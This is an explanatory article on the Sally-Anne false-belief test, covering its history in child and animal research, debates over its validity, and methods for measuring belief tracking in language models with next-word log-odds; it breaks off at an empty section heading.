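# The Sally-Anne false-belief test as a measure of mental-state tracking in language models

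## The Sally-Anne story and how a language model is given it

The Sally-Anne test is a short story with a question at the end. Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves the room. While she is away, Anne moves the marble from the basket to a box. Sally comes back. Where will she look for her marble? The right answer is the basket, because Sally did not see Anne move the marble and still believes it is where she left it. Psychologists devised the test in the 1980s to study theory of mind in children. Theory of mind is the ability to attribute mental states such as beliefs and desires to others and to predict behaviour from them. The test is the best-known false-belief task, a test in which the right answer depends on what a character wrongly believes. Researchers now also give it as written text to large language models, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and they disagree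 about how much a right answer from a model proves.

### The parts of the story

Sally puts the marble away herself, so there is little doubt about where she believes it is at the outset. In *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models*, Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn (2026) tested 17 language models on stories of this kind. They call the place where the object is first put the Start location and the place where it ends up the End location.

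The right answer depends on Sally being out of the room when Anne moves the marble. If Sally stayed and watched Anne move it, then went to look for it, the right answer would be the box. Researchers use that version as a comparison and call it the true-belief control.

When Anne moves the marble, Sally's belief about its location becomes false, though nothing in Sally's mind has changed. When Sally returns, she has a reason to act on that belief only if she wants the marble, which the story mostly takes for granted. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett (1991) argued more generally that an animal does what it thinks will produce what it wants, so its behaviour reveals what it believes only to someone who already knows what it wants.

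The experimenter finally asks the test question, "Where will Sally look for her marble?" Some experimenters ask where she thinks it is instead. In *Two reasons to abandon the false belief task*, Bloom and German (2000) argue that to answer, a child has to follow two characters, realise that Sally could not have seen the switch, remember both locations, and understand that the question is about where Sally *will* look. A child who takes it to be about where she *should* look has a good reason to say "the box".

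A single answer is hard to interpret because a child can go wrong in many ways. The psychologists Simon Baron-Cohen, Alan Leslie and Uta Frith, who introduced the Sally and Anne dolls in 1985, therefore added two control questions. The reality question is "Where is the marble really?" and the memory question is "Where was the marble in the beginning?" A child who says Sally will look in the box may have forgotten that the marble was first in the basket, and the memory question checks for this. A child who missed the move will give the correct answer, "the basket", for the wrong reason, but will then fail the reality question.

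The controls leave one gap. In the standard story the test question and the memory question have the same answer, so a child who mistakes one for the other gets everything right. The true-belief control closes the gap, because there the two answers differ:

| Question | Anne moves the marble while Sally is away | Anne moves the marble while Sally watches |
|---|---|---|
| Where will Sally look? | basket | box |
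| Where is the marble really? | box | box |
| Where was it in the beginning? | basket | basket |

### Why the belief has to be false

The false-belief test is built around a mistake because of an argument about chimpanzees. Premack and Woodruff (1978) asked whether a chimpanzee has a theory of mind. They used the word "theory" because nobody can observe mental states directly, and because a system of inferences about them yields predictions of what others will do. They showed Sarah, a fourteen-year-old chimpanzee, thirty-second videotapes of a man in a cage struggling to get at bananas that were, for instance, too high up or behind a heavy box. They then offered her two photographs, one of which showed a solution, such as the man stepping onto a box. Sarah chose correctly on 21 of 24 trials, and all three errors came from one of the four problems.

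Premack and Woodruff took this to mean that Sarah attributed a purpose to the man, along with the knowledge of how to achieve it. As alternative explanations, they suggested that she might have been completing a familiar sequence of events by association, or choosing what she would do herself in the man's place. They saw that a better test would have to separate the subject's knowledge of what someone else knows from its knowledge of the world. They sketched an experiment in which Sarah would watch a film of one person watching a film of another, but they had not yet run it.

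The banana films don't separate the man's view of the situation from the facts. Stepping onto a box really does bring the bananas within reach, so an animal that knows about boxes and bananas can pick the right photograph without considering what the man thinks. Dennett (1978), in *Beliefs about Beliefs*, and other philosophers raised this problem in commentaries that the journal printed with the chimpanzee research. Bloom and German give an example in which A knows there is chocolate in the basket and sees B hunting for food. A may well predict that B will look in the basket, and may be right, but A could have made that prediction from the location of the chocolate alone.

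The rules "people look where the thing is" and "people look where they believe the thing is" give the same prediction whenever the belief is true, so no number of correct predictions about well-informed people can show which rule a subject is using. When the belief is false, the rules predict that the person will look in different places.

One of the commentators, the philosopher Gilbert Harman, proposed an experiment that already contains most of the Sally-Anne story. In it, as recounted in *Three decades of False Belief Task* (Balmaceda, 2016), a chimpanzee sees a second chimpanzee watch someone put a banana into an opaque container. While the second chimpanzee is distracted, someone moves the banana to a similar container nearby. Harman argued that the first chimpanzee has a conception of belief if it expects the second to search the original container.

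Dennett's inspiration was a puppet show he saw in 1964, according to the notes to Neurodiving's *An Intellectualist Fossil*, a podcast interview with him. He also concluded from the show that experimenters should watch for spontaneous reactions such as laughter and avoid verbal questions, which he thought would make the results impossible to interpret. Psychologists did not adopt this advice, and the version for language models is entirely verbal, in both the story and the response.

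Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner turned the philosophers' proposal into an experiment with children in 1983. In the scheme they drew from the commentaries, as Balmaceda describes it, the subject and another person both observe a state of affairs, x. While the other person is away, the subject sees it change unexpectedly to y. The subject now knows that y holds and that the other person still believes x. In Wimmer and Perner's story, a boy called Maxi puts chocolate in one cupboard, and his mother moves it to another while he is out. They acted this out with cardboard figures and asked the children where Maxi would look.

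They also added two scenes in which Maxi has the same false belief but different aims. In one, he wants to keep the chocolate from his brother, so he names a cupboard he believes is empty and unknowingly sends his brother to the chocolate. In the other, he tells his grandfather truthfully where he thinks the chocolate is, but he is wrong. To predict both statements, a child has to combine Maxi's belief with his aim and cannot rely on a fixed rule such as "Maxi always names the old place".

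To make the task simple enough for children with autism, Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith shortened the plot and replaced the cardboard figures with dolls named Sally and Anne. Their version became the standard one.

### Two forms of the task and two orders of belief

Psychologists call the stories of Maxi's chocolate and Sally's marble unexpected-transfer tasks, in which someone moves an object without the character's knowledge. In the other common form, unexpected contents, a container holds something other than what its label or appearance suggests. Buttelmann (2014) lists both forms as the tests behind the traditional view of when children come to understand false belief.

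The usual example of unexpected contents uses a tube of Smarties, a British sweet. The experimenter shows a child the closed tube and asks what is in it. The child says Smarties. The experimenter opens the tube to show that it contains pencils, closes it again, and asks what a friend who has not seen inside will say. The right answer is "Smarties". Experimenters often also ask what the child first thought was in the tube, which tests whether children can attribute a false belief to themselves. Balmaceda traces the idea to research on whether children can tell appearance from reality, which used props such as a sponge that looked like a rock.

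Sally's mistaken belief comes from what she did and saw, which the story has to report, while the friend's comes from what everybody knows about Smarties tubes, so a subject needs that knowledge as well as the story. A subject may therefore do well on one form and badly on the other for reasons that have little to do with beliefs.

Questions also differ in how many minds they involve. A first-order question concerns a belief about the world, such as Sally's belief that the marble is in the basket. A second-order question concerns a belief about a belief. Gross's *Inferring mental states from animated faces in autism* gives an example from the same story, in which Anne thinks that Sally thinks the marble is in the basket. Without changes, the Sally-Anne story is a poor second-order test, because "the basket" is correct at both levels. It needs an extra event, such as Sally secretly watching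 through the window as Anne moves the marble. Sally then knows the marble is in the box, but Anne still thinks that Sally will go to the basket. The nesting can continue, as in "Harry doubts that Mary knows that John thinks he will win", an example from Premack and Woodruff, who thought that about four such steps are enough to make people uncomfortable.

### What a language model is

A language model is a computer program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. These probabilities depend on numbers called parameters, of which current models have billions. Developers set the parameters by training the program to predict each next piece of text in an enormous collection of writing, adjusting them slightly each time to make the piece that actually followed more probable. They don't write in any rules about Sally or about beliefs. To produce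 text, the program picks a next piece according to its probabilities, adds it to the end, and repeats this with the longer text.

The pieces are called tokens. A token is often a whole short word and sometimes a fragment of a longer one, so that "basket" might be one token and "cupboard" two, "cup" and "board". Take the story followed by the words "Sally thinks the marble is in the". A model might assign a probability of 0.55 to "basket" and 0.30 to "box", and spread the rest over many thousands of other tokens. (These figures are invented.) This is what researchers mean by a next-word probability. When a word consists of several tokens, its probability is a product:

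p("cupboard" | story) = p("cup" | story) × p("board" | story + "cup")

The bar means "given". A token such as "box" can also be the beginning of a longer word, like "boxcar", and some of its probability then belongs to that word. Kouwenhoven and colleagues correct for this, so their figures are for the complete location word.

A model that has had only this prediction training is called a base model. It continues text, so it does not always answer questions. Given "Where will Sally look?", it may write another question, because questions often come in lists in its training text. Developers make an instruction-tuned model by training a base model further to follow requests, typically on sample requests with good answers and often on pairs of answers in which one is better. A reasoning model has had still more training, often with rewards for final answers that a program can check, as in mathematics.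 It usually writes out intermediate steps before it answers.

Kouwenhoven and colleagues sort their models into the three groups by intended capability, because developers train models with the same label in different ways. For example, the instruction-tuned Llama 3 models were trained on both sample answers and preferences between answers, while the instruction-tuned K2-V2 was trained only on sample answers. The stages also build on one another, so a difference between a base model and a reasoning model reflects the combined effect of all the training after the base model, not just the training in reasoning.

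### Asking a question or leaving a sentence unfinished

A researcher can give the Sally-Anne test to a language model in two ways. One is to supply the story, ask "Where will Sally look for her marble?", and let the model write a reply. This is close to how children are tested, and the control questions can follow in the same way. It suits models trained to answer questions, and it lets a reasoning model work through who saw what. But someone has to decide how to score a reply such as "She will look around the room". If the model picks its words partly at random, it can also answer "basket" on one run and "box" on the next for the same story.

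The alternative is to stop the text just before the location. The last sentence might be "Sally thinks the marble is in the", which names her belief, or "Sally goes to get the marble from the", which mentions only an action. The researcher then reads the model's probabilities for "basket" and "box" directly, and Kouwenhoven and colleagues count the more probable word as the model's answer. The method works on base models, so researchers can study what prediction training produces on its own. It can also detect a slight preference that a written answer would hide. Because it requires access to the probabilities, researchers mostly apply it to models whose parameters they can download. It also leaves a reasoning model no room for intermediate steps, because it measures only the probabilities the model assigns as soon as the story breaks off.

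## What the test measures in people

Wimmer and Perner gave children aged three to nine two Maxi-type stories and counted them as correct only if they pointed to the original location both times. According to the abstract, reproduced in PsychTable's *Theory of Mind*, none of the three- to four-year-olds did so, compared with 57% of those aged four to six and 86% of those aged six to nine. Forgetting explains few of the errors: when four- to six-year-olds answered wrongly, they had forgotten the original location in only about a fifth of cases. Children who correctly predicted where Maxi would search were also right 85% of the time about where he would send his brother and his grandfather. This rate did not vary with age, so children who could follow Maxi's belief could usually combine it with his aims.

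### The shift around age four

Hundreds of experiments followed, and some psychologists came to doubt that there was any sharp change with age. *Meta-Analysis of Theory-of-Mind Development* (Wellman, Cross and Watson, 2001) pooled 178 studies to test this. The studies contained 591 conditions, each one group of children who did one version of the task. The main analysis used 362 conditions in which the children judged someone else's belief and nearly all passed the control questions.

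At 30 months, the youngest age in the data, children gave the wrong answer more than 80% of the time. At 44 months they were right half the time. Wellman and colleagues fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the proportion of correct answers. The odds rose by a factor of 2.94 with each year of age, from even at 44 months to 2.94 to 1, or about 75% correct, at 56 months.

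Almost all the studies offered two answers, so a child who guessed would be right half the time. Children up to about 41 months did reliably worse than that, and children from about 48 months did reliably better. The younger children consistently said that Maxi would look where the chocolate really was, which confusion alone would not explain.

Many details of the procedure did not affect performance. Children did about equally well whether the experimenter asked where Maxi would look or what he would think, whether he was a doll or a real person, and whether the story involved a moved object or a misleading container. They were also no better at reporting their own past false beliefs than at attributing false beliefs to others. Four changes each roughly doubled the odds of a correct answer: presenting the move as a trick, letting the child take part in it, spelling out the character's mental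 state, and removing the object before the question. These changes helped children of all ages about equally, which Wellman and colleagues took as evidence of a real change in children's concepts. If the task's difficulty had merely hidden an early understanding, easing it should have helped the youngest children most. The odds of a correct answer also varied by country. They were 2.27 times higher for Australian than for American children, and 1.48 times higher for American than for Japanese children, but performance rose with age in much the same way everywhere.

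The pass rate can vary considerably with how strictly experimenters score the answers. *False belief understanding and “cool” inhibitory control in 3-and 4-years-old Italian children* reports a study with the Smarties tube in which 68% of four-year-olds correctly reported their own earlier belief, 38% correctly predicted another person's, and 30% got both right. For three-year-olds, the figures were 42%, 19% and 15%.

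### The autism study and its replications

Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith (1985) made the Sally-Anne test famous with an experiment on 20 autistic children, 14 children with Down syndrome and 27 typically developing preschoolers. Four of the autistic children passed (20%), compared with 12 of the children with Down syndrome (86%) and 23 of the preschoolers (85%). Every child answered the reality and memory questions correctly. The autistic children also had a higher average verbal mental age than the children with Down syndrome. The researchers concluded that autistic children have a specific difficulty with attributing beliefs, separate from general ability.

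Gernsbacher and Yergeau (2019), in *Empirical Failures of the Claim*, dispute this conclusion and much of the research that grew out of it. They quote six later papers that did not reproduce the 1985 result. A single null result from a small study is weak evidence, but Gernsbacher and Yergeau could pool the replications of a related picture-ordering task by the same three psychologists. The gap between autistic and typically developing children was 1.7 standard deviations in the original study and 0.04 in the replications.

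Gernsbacher and Yergeau also object that failure is not specific to autism. Children with language impairments, cerebral palsy or epilepsy often fail too, as do deaf and blind children and, in later work, children with Down syndrome. Language skill seems to account for much of this. In individual studies they cite, comprehension of spoken language predicted nearly half the variation in false-belief scores, and vocabulary predicted nearly three quarters. In comparisons of autistic and non-autistic participants, vocabulary predicted scores better than diagnosis did. A low score is therefore weak evidence that someone has no concept of belief.

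### Failing with a theory of mind

Bloom and German had already concluded from problems of this kind that psychologists should stop using the false-belief task as a test of theory of mind. One of their reasons is that passing takes abilities besides theory of mind. Beliefs are usually true, and people usually do what will get them what they want, so a child has to override both expectations to answer "the basket".

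Bloom and German support this with tasks that have the same structure but involve no beliefs. In the false-photograph task, someone photographs a scene, the scene changes, and the experimenter asks what the photograph shows. Three-year-olds fail. In the screens task, the experimenter puts a marble in a box, hides the box and a basket behind a screen, and sets out a replica of each in front. The experimenter then puts a second marble in the replica box and moves it to the replica basket. Three-year-olds also fail when asked where the marble behind the screen is. Like the false-belief task, both tasks require the child to set aside a vivid present fact. In the studies that Bloom and German review, older autistic children passed both tasks but failed the false-belief task. The two psychologists therefore accept that those children had a particular problem with beliefs, but they don't think anyone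 can say the same of three-year-olds.

A later experiment with 230 children aged three to six supports the same conclusion. *Are the classic false belief tasks cursed?* reports that the younger children did as well as the older ones when they did not have to ignore what they themselves knew. This is hard to reconcile with Wellman and colleagues' finding that easier versions of the test improved performance similarly at all ages. The two results may be compatible if, in the versions Wellman and colleagues pooled, the child still knew where the object was, or at least knew that it was no longer where Maxi had put it.

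Bloom and German's other reason is that children understand a good deal about minds before they can pass the test. In an experiment by Daniela O'Neill, two-year-olds watched an attractive toy being put on a high shelf while their parent was either in the room or away. When they later asked the parent for help, they named the toy and pointed to its place more often if the parent had been away. Even younger children can pretend, follow another person's gaze and copy an action that an adult tried and failed to complete. *The contributions of language and inhibitory control to false belief reasoning* outlines the usual developmental sequence, in which children understand differing desires at around 18 months, false belief only at four or five, and hidden emotions later still. On this evidence, a child who fails the Sally-Anne test may lack only an understanding of false belief, or may simply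 find the test hard.

### Passing without a concept of belief

Bloom and German still thought it would be big news if a two-year-old or a chimpanzee passed the test. *What Do False-Belief Tests Show?* (Jacob, 2020) describes a study by William Fabricius and colleagues (2010) in which most of the five- and six-year-olds who passed a false-belief task failed a true-belief one. This is a reason to doubt even a pass, because a child who understands beliefs should find the true-belief story at least as easy.

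Fabricius proposes that these children follow a cruder rule. Sally can't see the marble, so she doesn't know where it is, and people who don't know get things wrong. Of the two places to look, the basket is the wrong one, so the child answers correctly without working out what Sally believes. In the true-belief story, Sally watches the marble go into the box, perhaps leaves for a moment, and comes back to two closed containers. A child who applies the same rule will reason that she can't see the marble and will get it wrong, and will incorrectly answer "basket". Three-year-olds typically show the reverse pattern, passing true-belief tasks and failing false-belief ones, as they would if they simply named the marble's real location. Only a child who gets both stories right has given a pair of answers that neither rule can produce.

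Jacob points out that in Fabricius's true-belief tasks, someone moved the toy while the character was away and then put it back. The character's belief was therefore true partly by luck, and a child might reasonably hesitate to treat it as knowledge.

Hannes Rakoczy and Nese Oktay-Gür (2020) suspected that children have difficulty with true-belief tasks because of the question itself. If everyone present saw where the object went, it is pointless for an adult to ask where Sally will look for it, and an older child may search for a hidden catch. In seven experiments with children aged four to seven, they changed such features of the task, and some of the changes removed the difficulty. This is good evidence against Fabricius, at least for these children, because a child who lacked the concept of belief should have kept failing. A third possibility is that true-belief tasks strain the memory.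 Pesch, Semenov and Carlson (2020) raised it in *The Path to Fully Representational Theory of Mind* and compared working memory with performance on true- and false-belief tasks in 85 four- and five-year-olds.

### Consistency and links with other tests

Whatever the task measures, a child should get much the same result from one week to the next. Nobody checked this for more than a decade. The first study to do so, *Test-Retest Reliability for False-Belief Tasks* (1996), showed videos of false-belief stories to 23 children with an average age of just over four. Hughes, Adlam and colleagues judged the children's results too inconsistent to be acceptable and suspected that the videos were the cause, in *Good test-retest reliability for standard and advanced false-belief tasks* (2000). They used puppets and storybooks instead, and found good reliability for most tasks and very strong agreement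 between the two sessions for children's total scores across several tasks. This held for children of high and low ability, and is a reason to use a set of stories rather than a single one.

A reliable test may still measure something other than understanding of minds, such as vocabulary. If false-belief tasks measure a general ability to understand minds, people who do well on them should also do well on other tests of that ability and in social life. Gernsbacher and Yergeau find little sign of either. They averaged results from 27 samples that had taken two popular tests for older children and adults. In Strange Stories, people explain why characters say things they do not literally mean. In Reading the Mind in the Eyes, people match photographs of eyes to words for mental states. The average correlation between the two tests was 0.089, so scores on one account for less than 1% of the variation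 in the other. False-belief tasks did not correlate significantly with the Eyes test in samples of 100 and 90 autistic people, and in some studies different false-belief tasks did not correlate with each other. Gernsbacher and Yergeau also list dozens of studies in which theory-of-mind scores did not predict empathy, everyday social skills or relations with peers.

Other researchers have had better results. *Measuring theory of mind across middle childhood* reports a study of 460 children aged seven to thirteen, which compared Strange Stories with a task in which children explain the behaviour of characters in silent films. Scores on the two correlated strongly, even after controlling for verbal ability, and were stable over a month. Kouwenhoven and colleagues, who think the false-belief test captures an essential part of theory of mind, cite further evidence that it correlates with detecting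 lies, understanding non-literal language and avoiding social blunders.

Much of the disagreement depends on which tests one compares. Explaining a silent film is similar to explaining a strange remark, but naming the emotion in a pair of eyes is rather different. Also, most of the samples that Gernsbacher and Yergeau list are of adults or older children, most of whom can pass a simple false-belief task, and a test that nearly everyone passes can't correlate strongly with anything. A child's answer about Sally's marble could still reflect an ability to reason about beliefs, but these points don't justify assuming that it measures social understanding in general.

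### Infants and apes

If three-year-olds fail because the task is too demanding, an easier method might show that much younger children track other people's beliefs. Kristine Onishi and Renée Baillargeon (2005) tried this with 15-month-olds by measuring how long they looked at a scene, on the assumption that infants look longer at what surprises them. The infants watched a person and two boxes, one of which held an object she wanted. The object then moved to the other box, sometimes while she could see it and sometimes while she was away. Infants looked longer when she reached into the box that did not match her belief, whether that belief was true or false. Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007) used an eye-tracker and found that two-year-olds looked in advance at the empty location where a mistaken person was about to search. Cognition and Culture's *If teleology is the answer, what was the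 question?* treats both studies as strong evidence that children have expectations based on others' beliefs before they can answer a question about those beliefs.

Many such findings have since proved hard to reproduce. Two researchers from the 2007 study joined a repeat of it in two laboratories, with 160 toddlers and, as far as possible, the original materials. *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)* reports that only about half the toddlers looked towards the right place even when they did not need to consider a belief, so the method could not show whether toddlers understand false beliefs. A much larger collaboration then used new films to compare a character who knew where something was with one who did not. According to *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults*, the 703 adults' looks differed between the two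 cases as predicted, but the 521 toddlers' looks did not. Toddlers in the pilot studies had anticipated simple goal-directed actions, so the new method seems to have worked at least to that extent.

There is also little evidence that the infant and preschool tests measure the same developing ability. In *Testing the stability of theory of mind*, Poulin-Dubois, Azar and colleagues (2020) found no link between children's looking times at 14 and 18 months and the same children's performance on false-belief tasks at four or five.

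Some positive results remain. In *Toddlers' social evaluations of agents who act on false beliefs* (Woo, 2022), toddlers watched two characters open boxes for someone who wanted a particular toy. When the characters had not seen the toy being moved, toddlers preferred the one who opened the box where it used to be, even though it was no longer there. They seem to have judged the characters by what each was trying to do.

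Even reliable success would not settle what infants represent. Butterfill and Apperly (2013), in *How to Construct a Minimal Theory of Mind*, argue that a simpler system could track beliefs within limits, and pass many false-belief tasks, without representing beliefs as such. Tyler Burge goes further, proposing that young children attribute to people only the kind of sensory registration that biologists attribute to snails and ticks. Jacob replies that young children respond differently to someone who is ignorant and someone who is mistaken, which Burge's proposal can't easily explain. Kouwenhoven and colleagues cite this reply as a rebuttal of doubts about what passing requires, but its target is Burge's proposal. Jacob agrees with Bloom and German that failing a verbal task does not show an inability to attribute false beliefs, and he takes no position on the weak correlations between tests.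 Part of his evidence comes from toddler experiments, so the doubts about replication apply to it too. Moll, Ni and Stekeler-Weithofer (2022), in *Ontogenetic steps of understanding beliefs*, offer a compromise in which toddlers first handle false beliefs practically, while dealing with a misinformed person, and only later can reason about them as onlookers.

Krupenye and colleagues (2016) used the same method to revisit the question Premack and Woodruff had asked about chimpanzees. They showed great apes films in which a person watched an ape-like character hide, and then left. While the person was away, the character moved and then ran off. When the person came back to search, the apes tended to look first at the place where the person wrongly believed the character to be. Since the character had gone, the apes could not have been following its real location.

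Sceptics answer that an ape may have learned how people behave after seeing something hidden, without understanding what goes on in their minds. Trott, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Do Large Language Models know what humans know?*, review this dispute and favour a proposal by the philosopher Marta Halina. Any creature that infers mental states has to start from visible behaviour, so no single experiment can rule out the sceptics' explanation. But if an animal treats closed eyes, a turned head and an opaque barrier as the same kind of situation, it becomes more plausible that the animal understands that in each case the other individual can't see.

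### Learning about beliefs from language

The strong link between vocabulary and false-belief scores might exist only because the test is wordy, or it might mean that children learn about beliefs partly through language. Trott and colleagues describe three ways this could happen: children hear verbs such as "know" and "believe", which draw their attention to states they cannot see; they find in conversation that other people have different information; and they learn sentences such as "Mary thought that Fred went to the movies".

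In that last example, "Fred went to the movies" is what linguists call a complement, a sentence inside a larger one. The larger sentence can be true even if the complement is false, since Mary could have thought Fred went to the movies even if he stayed at home. A child who masters this construction can state a false belief without endorsing it, and can perhaps also think about one.

Courtney Hale and Helen Tager-Flusberg (2003) tested the idea by training 60 preschoolers. One group practised complement sentences, another practised false-belief tasks, and a control group practised relative clauses, which are also grammatically complex but do not report what anyone says or thinks. The complement group improved on both theory-of-mind tasks and the grammar they had practised. The false-belief group improved only on theory-of-mind tasks, and the control group did not improve on those tasks. This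 is better evidence than a correlation because the experimenters assigned the training. It doesn't show that complements are necessary, since the false-belief group improved without practising them.

Many deaf children acquire language late because their hearing parents do not sign fluently. Language-delayed deaf people do poorly on false-belief tasks, but Begby (2023), in *Theory of mind deficits in language delayed deaf subjects?*, questions whether this reveals a deficit in theory of mind. Westra (2016), in *Pragmatic Development and the False Belief Task*, raises a similar doubt about children in general. He argues that the ability to attribute beliefs is innate, and that talking with others helps children understand what the experimenter means by the question. That would also explain why children with fewer siblings, or fewer adult relatives nearby, are more likely to fail. The training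 results fit either view, since practice with sentences about what people say and think might teach children about beliefs or help them understand the question.

A language model offers another way to test the hypothesis because it can learn from sentences about beliefs without growing up among people. If a model trained only on text responds to what characters know, then exposure to language can in principle produce that behaviour without an innate ability or social experience. Trott and colleagues built their study on this reasoning. They acknowledge that GPT-3, the model they tested, was trained on more than 200 billion words, while a child hears an estimated 30 to 110 million by the age of ten.

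## Reading a belief attribution from next-word probabilities

Trott and colleagues wrote new stories for their experiment so that none could have been in GPT-3's training data. In one, a man called Sean finishes reading, puts his book in a box and takes a sweater out of a basket. Anna comes into the room. Sean goes to the kitchen to eat, and while he is away Anna moves the book to the basket. He then returns, wanting to read more. The text ends partway through a sentence, with either an explicit cue, "Sean thinks the book is in the", or an implicit one, "Sean goes to get the book from the".

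In the true-belief version, Sean watches Anna move the book before he goes to the kitchen. He comes back wanting to read more, and the text breaks off at the same point. Sean leaves and returns in both versions, so his absence alone does not distinguish them. The sweater is there to introduce the basket early, and each version mentions both places twice.

A model learns its probabilities from text written by people, who usually make a character who has missed an event act as if it hadn't happened. To predict such text well, the model needs probabilities for the word after "Sean goes to get the book from the" that depend on what Sean saw. If they do, "box" should be more probable relative to "basket" when Sean missed the move than when he watched it.

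### Log-odds

The researcher feeds the story to the model up to the final "the" and reads off the probabilities of "box", the Start location, and "basket", the End location. Suppose that in the false-belief version they are 0.30 and 0.10. (All the probabilities in this example are invented.) The remaining 0.60 belongs to other words, such as "kitchen" or "same". The log-odds combine the two location probabilities into one number:

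log-odds = log p(Start) − log p(End) = log [p(Start) / p(End)]

The ratio 0.30 / 0.10 is 3, and its natural logarithm gives log-odds of +1.10. A positive value means the Start location is more probable, a negative value means the End location is more probable, and zero means they are equally probable. Suppose the same model gives "box" a probability of 0.05 and "basket" 0.40 in the true-belief version. The ratio is then 0.125 and the log-odds are −2.08.

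The difference between the versions is 1.10 − (−2.08) = 3.18. The odds of "box" over "basket" are therefore 24 times as high when Sean missed the move as when he saw it.

Using a ratio removes the effect of the probability given to other words. If the model gave much more probability to "kitchen", and the probabilities of "box" and "basket" fell to 0.03 and 0.01, the log-odds would still be +1.10. Comparing the two versions also removes any preference that is the same in both. For example, "box" may be a more common word than "basket". If that triples its odds in both versions, both log-odds rise by 1.10 and the shift is still 3.18.

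Studies use different logarithm bases. Rivière, Jones and Trott (2026), in *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, use base 2, which would turn the values above into +1.58 and −3.00. The sign is the same in any base, but the sizes are comparable only after conversion to a common base.

Researchers can calculate log-odds for people too. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (Trott, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) compares the proportion of participants who named the Start location with the proportion who named the End location. If 40 readers write "box" and 10 write "basket", the log-odds are log 4, or +1.39. This number is only loosely comparable to a model's, because it describes disagreement among people who each gave one answer, while a model's number comes from a single pass through the text.

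### Sensitivity and accuracy

A second invented model has log-odds of +2.0 in the false-belief version and +0.5 in the true-belief version. The log-odds fall by 1.5 when Sean watches the move, as they should, but they stay positive, so "box" is the more probable location in both versions. If the more probable location counts as the answer, the model is correct only in the false-belief version.

Sensitivity is a reliable shift in log-odds between the false-belief and true-belief versions of a passage. Accuracy is the share of passages on which the log-odds have the right sign, which Rivière and colleagues define as above zero for a false-belief passage and zero or below for a true-belief passage. The second model is sensitive on this pair of passages, but its accuracy is only 50%.

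Separating the model's general bias from its response to Sean's knowledge shows why. The midpoint of +2.0 and +0.5 is +1.25, a bias towards "box" whatever Sean saw. Each version lies only 0.75 from that midpoint, so both values are positive. For the first model, the midpoint is −0.49 and each version lies 1.59 away, so the signs differ. A model gets both versions right only if its bias is smaller than half its shift between versions.

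Accuracy alone can therefore hide a real response to what a character knows. It can also exaggerate one, since log-odds of +0.1 and −0.1 count as two correct answers even though the shift between them is so small that a slight change of wording might reverse it.

A single pair of passages can't show that a shift is reliable. Both studies by Trott and colleagues therefore fit a regression that predicts a model's log-odds from four features of each passage: what the character knows, which cue ends the text, which location comes first and which comes last. The regression allows each story its own average log-odds and its own size of shift, which makes it harder for one peculiar story to produce the overall result. The researchers then fit it again without the character's knowledge and compare the two fits with a likelihood-ratio test:

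test statistic = 2 × (log-likelihood with knowledge − log-likelihood without it)

The statistic is large if the log-odds are much harder to predict without knowing what the character saw. By the usual 5% standard, a value above about 3.84 is unlikely to be due to chance. In the later study, Trott and colleagues tested 41 models. About two would have passed that standard by luck even if none were sensitive, so they applied a stricter one. The statistic does not depend on the direction of the shift, so the researcher has to check the direction separately.

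A model can be sensitive to a character's knowledge and still have low accuracy. All seven larger models in a supplementary test were sensitive in this way, but the least accurate was right on only 57.8% of passages.

### Locations made of several tokens

When a location consists of more than one token, Trott and colleagues add the tokens' log-probabilities, which is the same as multiplying their probabilities. The result can be too high because, in most current models, tokens mark the start of a word with a leading space but do not mark its end. The probability computed for "box" can therefore include that of longer words such as "boxcar", which is counted again when the longer word is scored. *Leading Whitespaces of Language Models' Subword Vocabulary Pose a Confound* (2024) proves that the probabilities of all possible words can then add up to more than 1.

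Pimentel and Meister (2024), in *How to Compute the Probability of a Word*, derive a correction. Write B(text) for the total probability, immediately after a text, of every token that begins a new word, together with the probability that the text ends there. Then:

p(word | story) = p(tokens | story) × B(story + word) / B(story)

The numerator excludes cases in which the word continues into a longer one. The denominator does the same for the last word of the story, since "the" could still have become "theory" and the researcher assumes it did not.

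The denominator depends only on the story, so it is the same for "box" and "basket" and cancels in the log-odds. What remains is:

corrected log-odds = uncorrected log-odds + log [B(story + "box") / B(story + "basket")]

Suppose, again with invented figures, that 10% of the probability after "box" goes to longer words such as "boxcar", and 1% after "basket" does. The correction is log (0.90 / 0.99), or about −0.10, so the first model's log-odds fall from +1.10 to +1.00. The chance that "box" turns into "boxcar" should hardly depend on what Sean saw, so the true-belief value will fall by about the same amount and the shift will barely change. The correction therefore matters more for accuracy than for sensitivity, because it can change the sign of log-odds that are close to zero. Pimentel and Meister repeated two earlier analyses, of reading times and of word lengths, with corrected probabilities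 and reached the same conclusions, although the measured values changed.

The correction also requires deciding whether punctuation counts as the end of a word. In these stories the location would naturally end the sentence, so the most likely next token is a full stop, which has no leading space. A researcher who counts a word as finished only when the next token has a leading space will treat the "box" in "box." as unfinished and discard most of its probability. Pimentel and Meister advise also counting punctuation that marks the end of a word. Kouwenhoven and colleagues, who apply the correction to the same stories, describe the location as a word delimited by white space, so it is unclear how they treat the full stop.

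### Choosing between two words or among all words

Log-odds compare only the two locations. In the false-belief example, "box" had a probability of 0.30 and "basket" 0.10. If "kitchen" had 0.35, the model's most likely continuation would be that Sean thinks the book is in the kitchen, but the passage would still count as correct because "box" is more probable than "basket".

To check how much comparing only the two locations affected accuracy, Trott and colleagues also took GPT-3's most probable next word from the whole vocabulary and marked it correct only if it was the right location. Accuracy fell from 74.5% to 73.4%, a difference of two of the 192 passages. When each location is a single token, the stricter score can't be higher, because the most probable word in the vocabulary is also more probable than the other location. The small gap means that when GPT-3 gave the right location a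 higher probability than the wrong one, the right location was nearly always the most probable next word overall.

The human participants could also answer with any word, since they typed into a blank, so the stricter score is the fairer comparison with them. A program that guesses at random would be right half the time under the looser score, which compares only the two locations, but almost never under the stricter one, which allows any of tens of thousands of tokens.

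Models trained to answer questions may be at a disadvantage when they have to complete a sentence instead. In the later study, Trott and colleagues therefore also tested 21 instruction-tuned models in a question-and-answer format. They gave each story as a user's message, followed by a question such as "Where does David think the wine is?", and began the model's reply with "David thinks the wine is in the". They then read the log-odds at that point as before. Average accuracy rose from 59.4% to 62%, so the sentence format had lowered these models' accuracy only slightly.

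### The sixteen versions of each story

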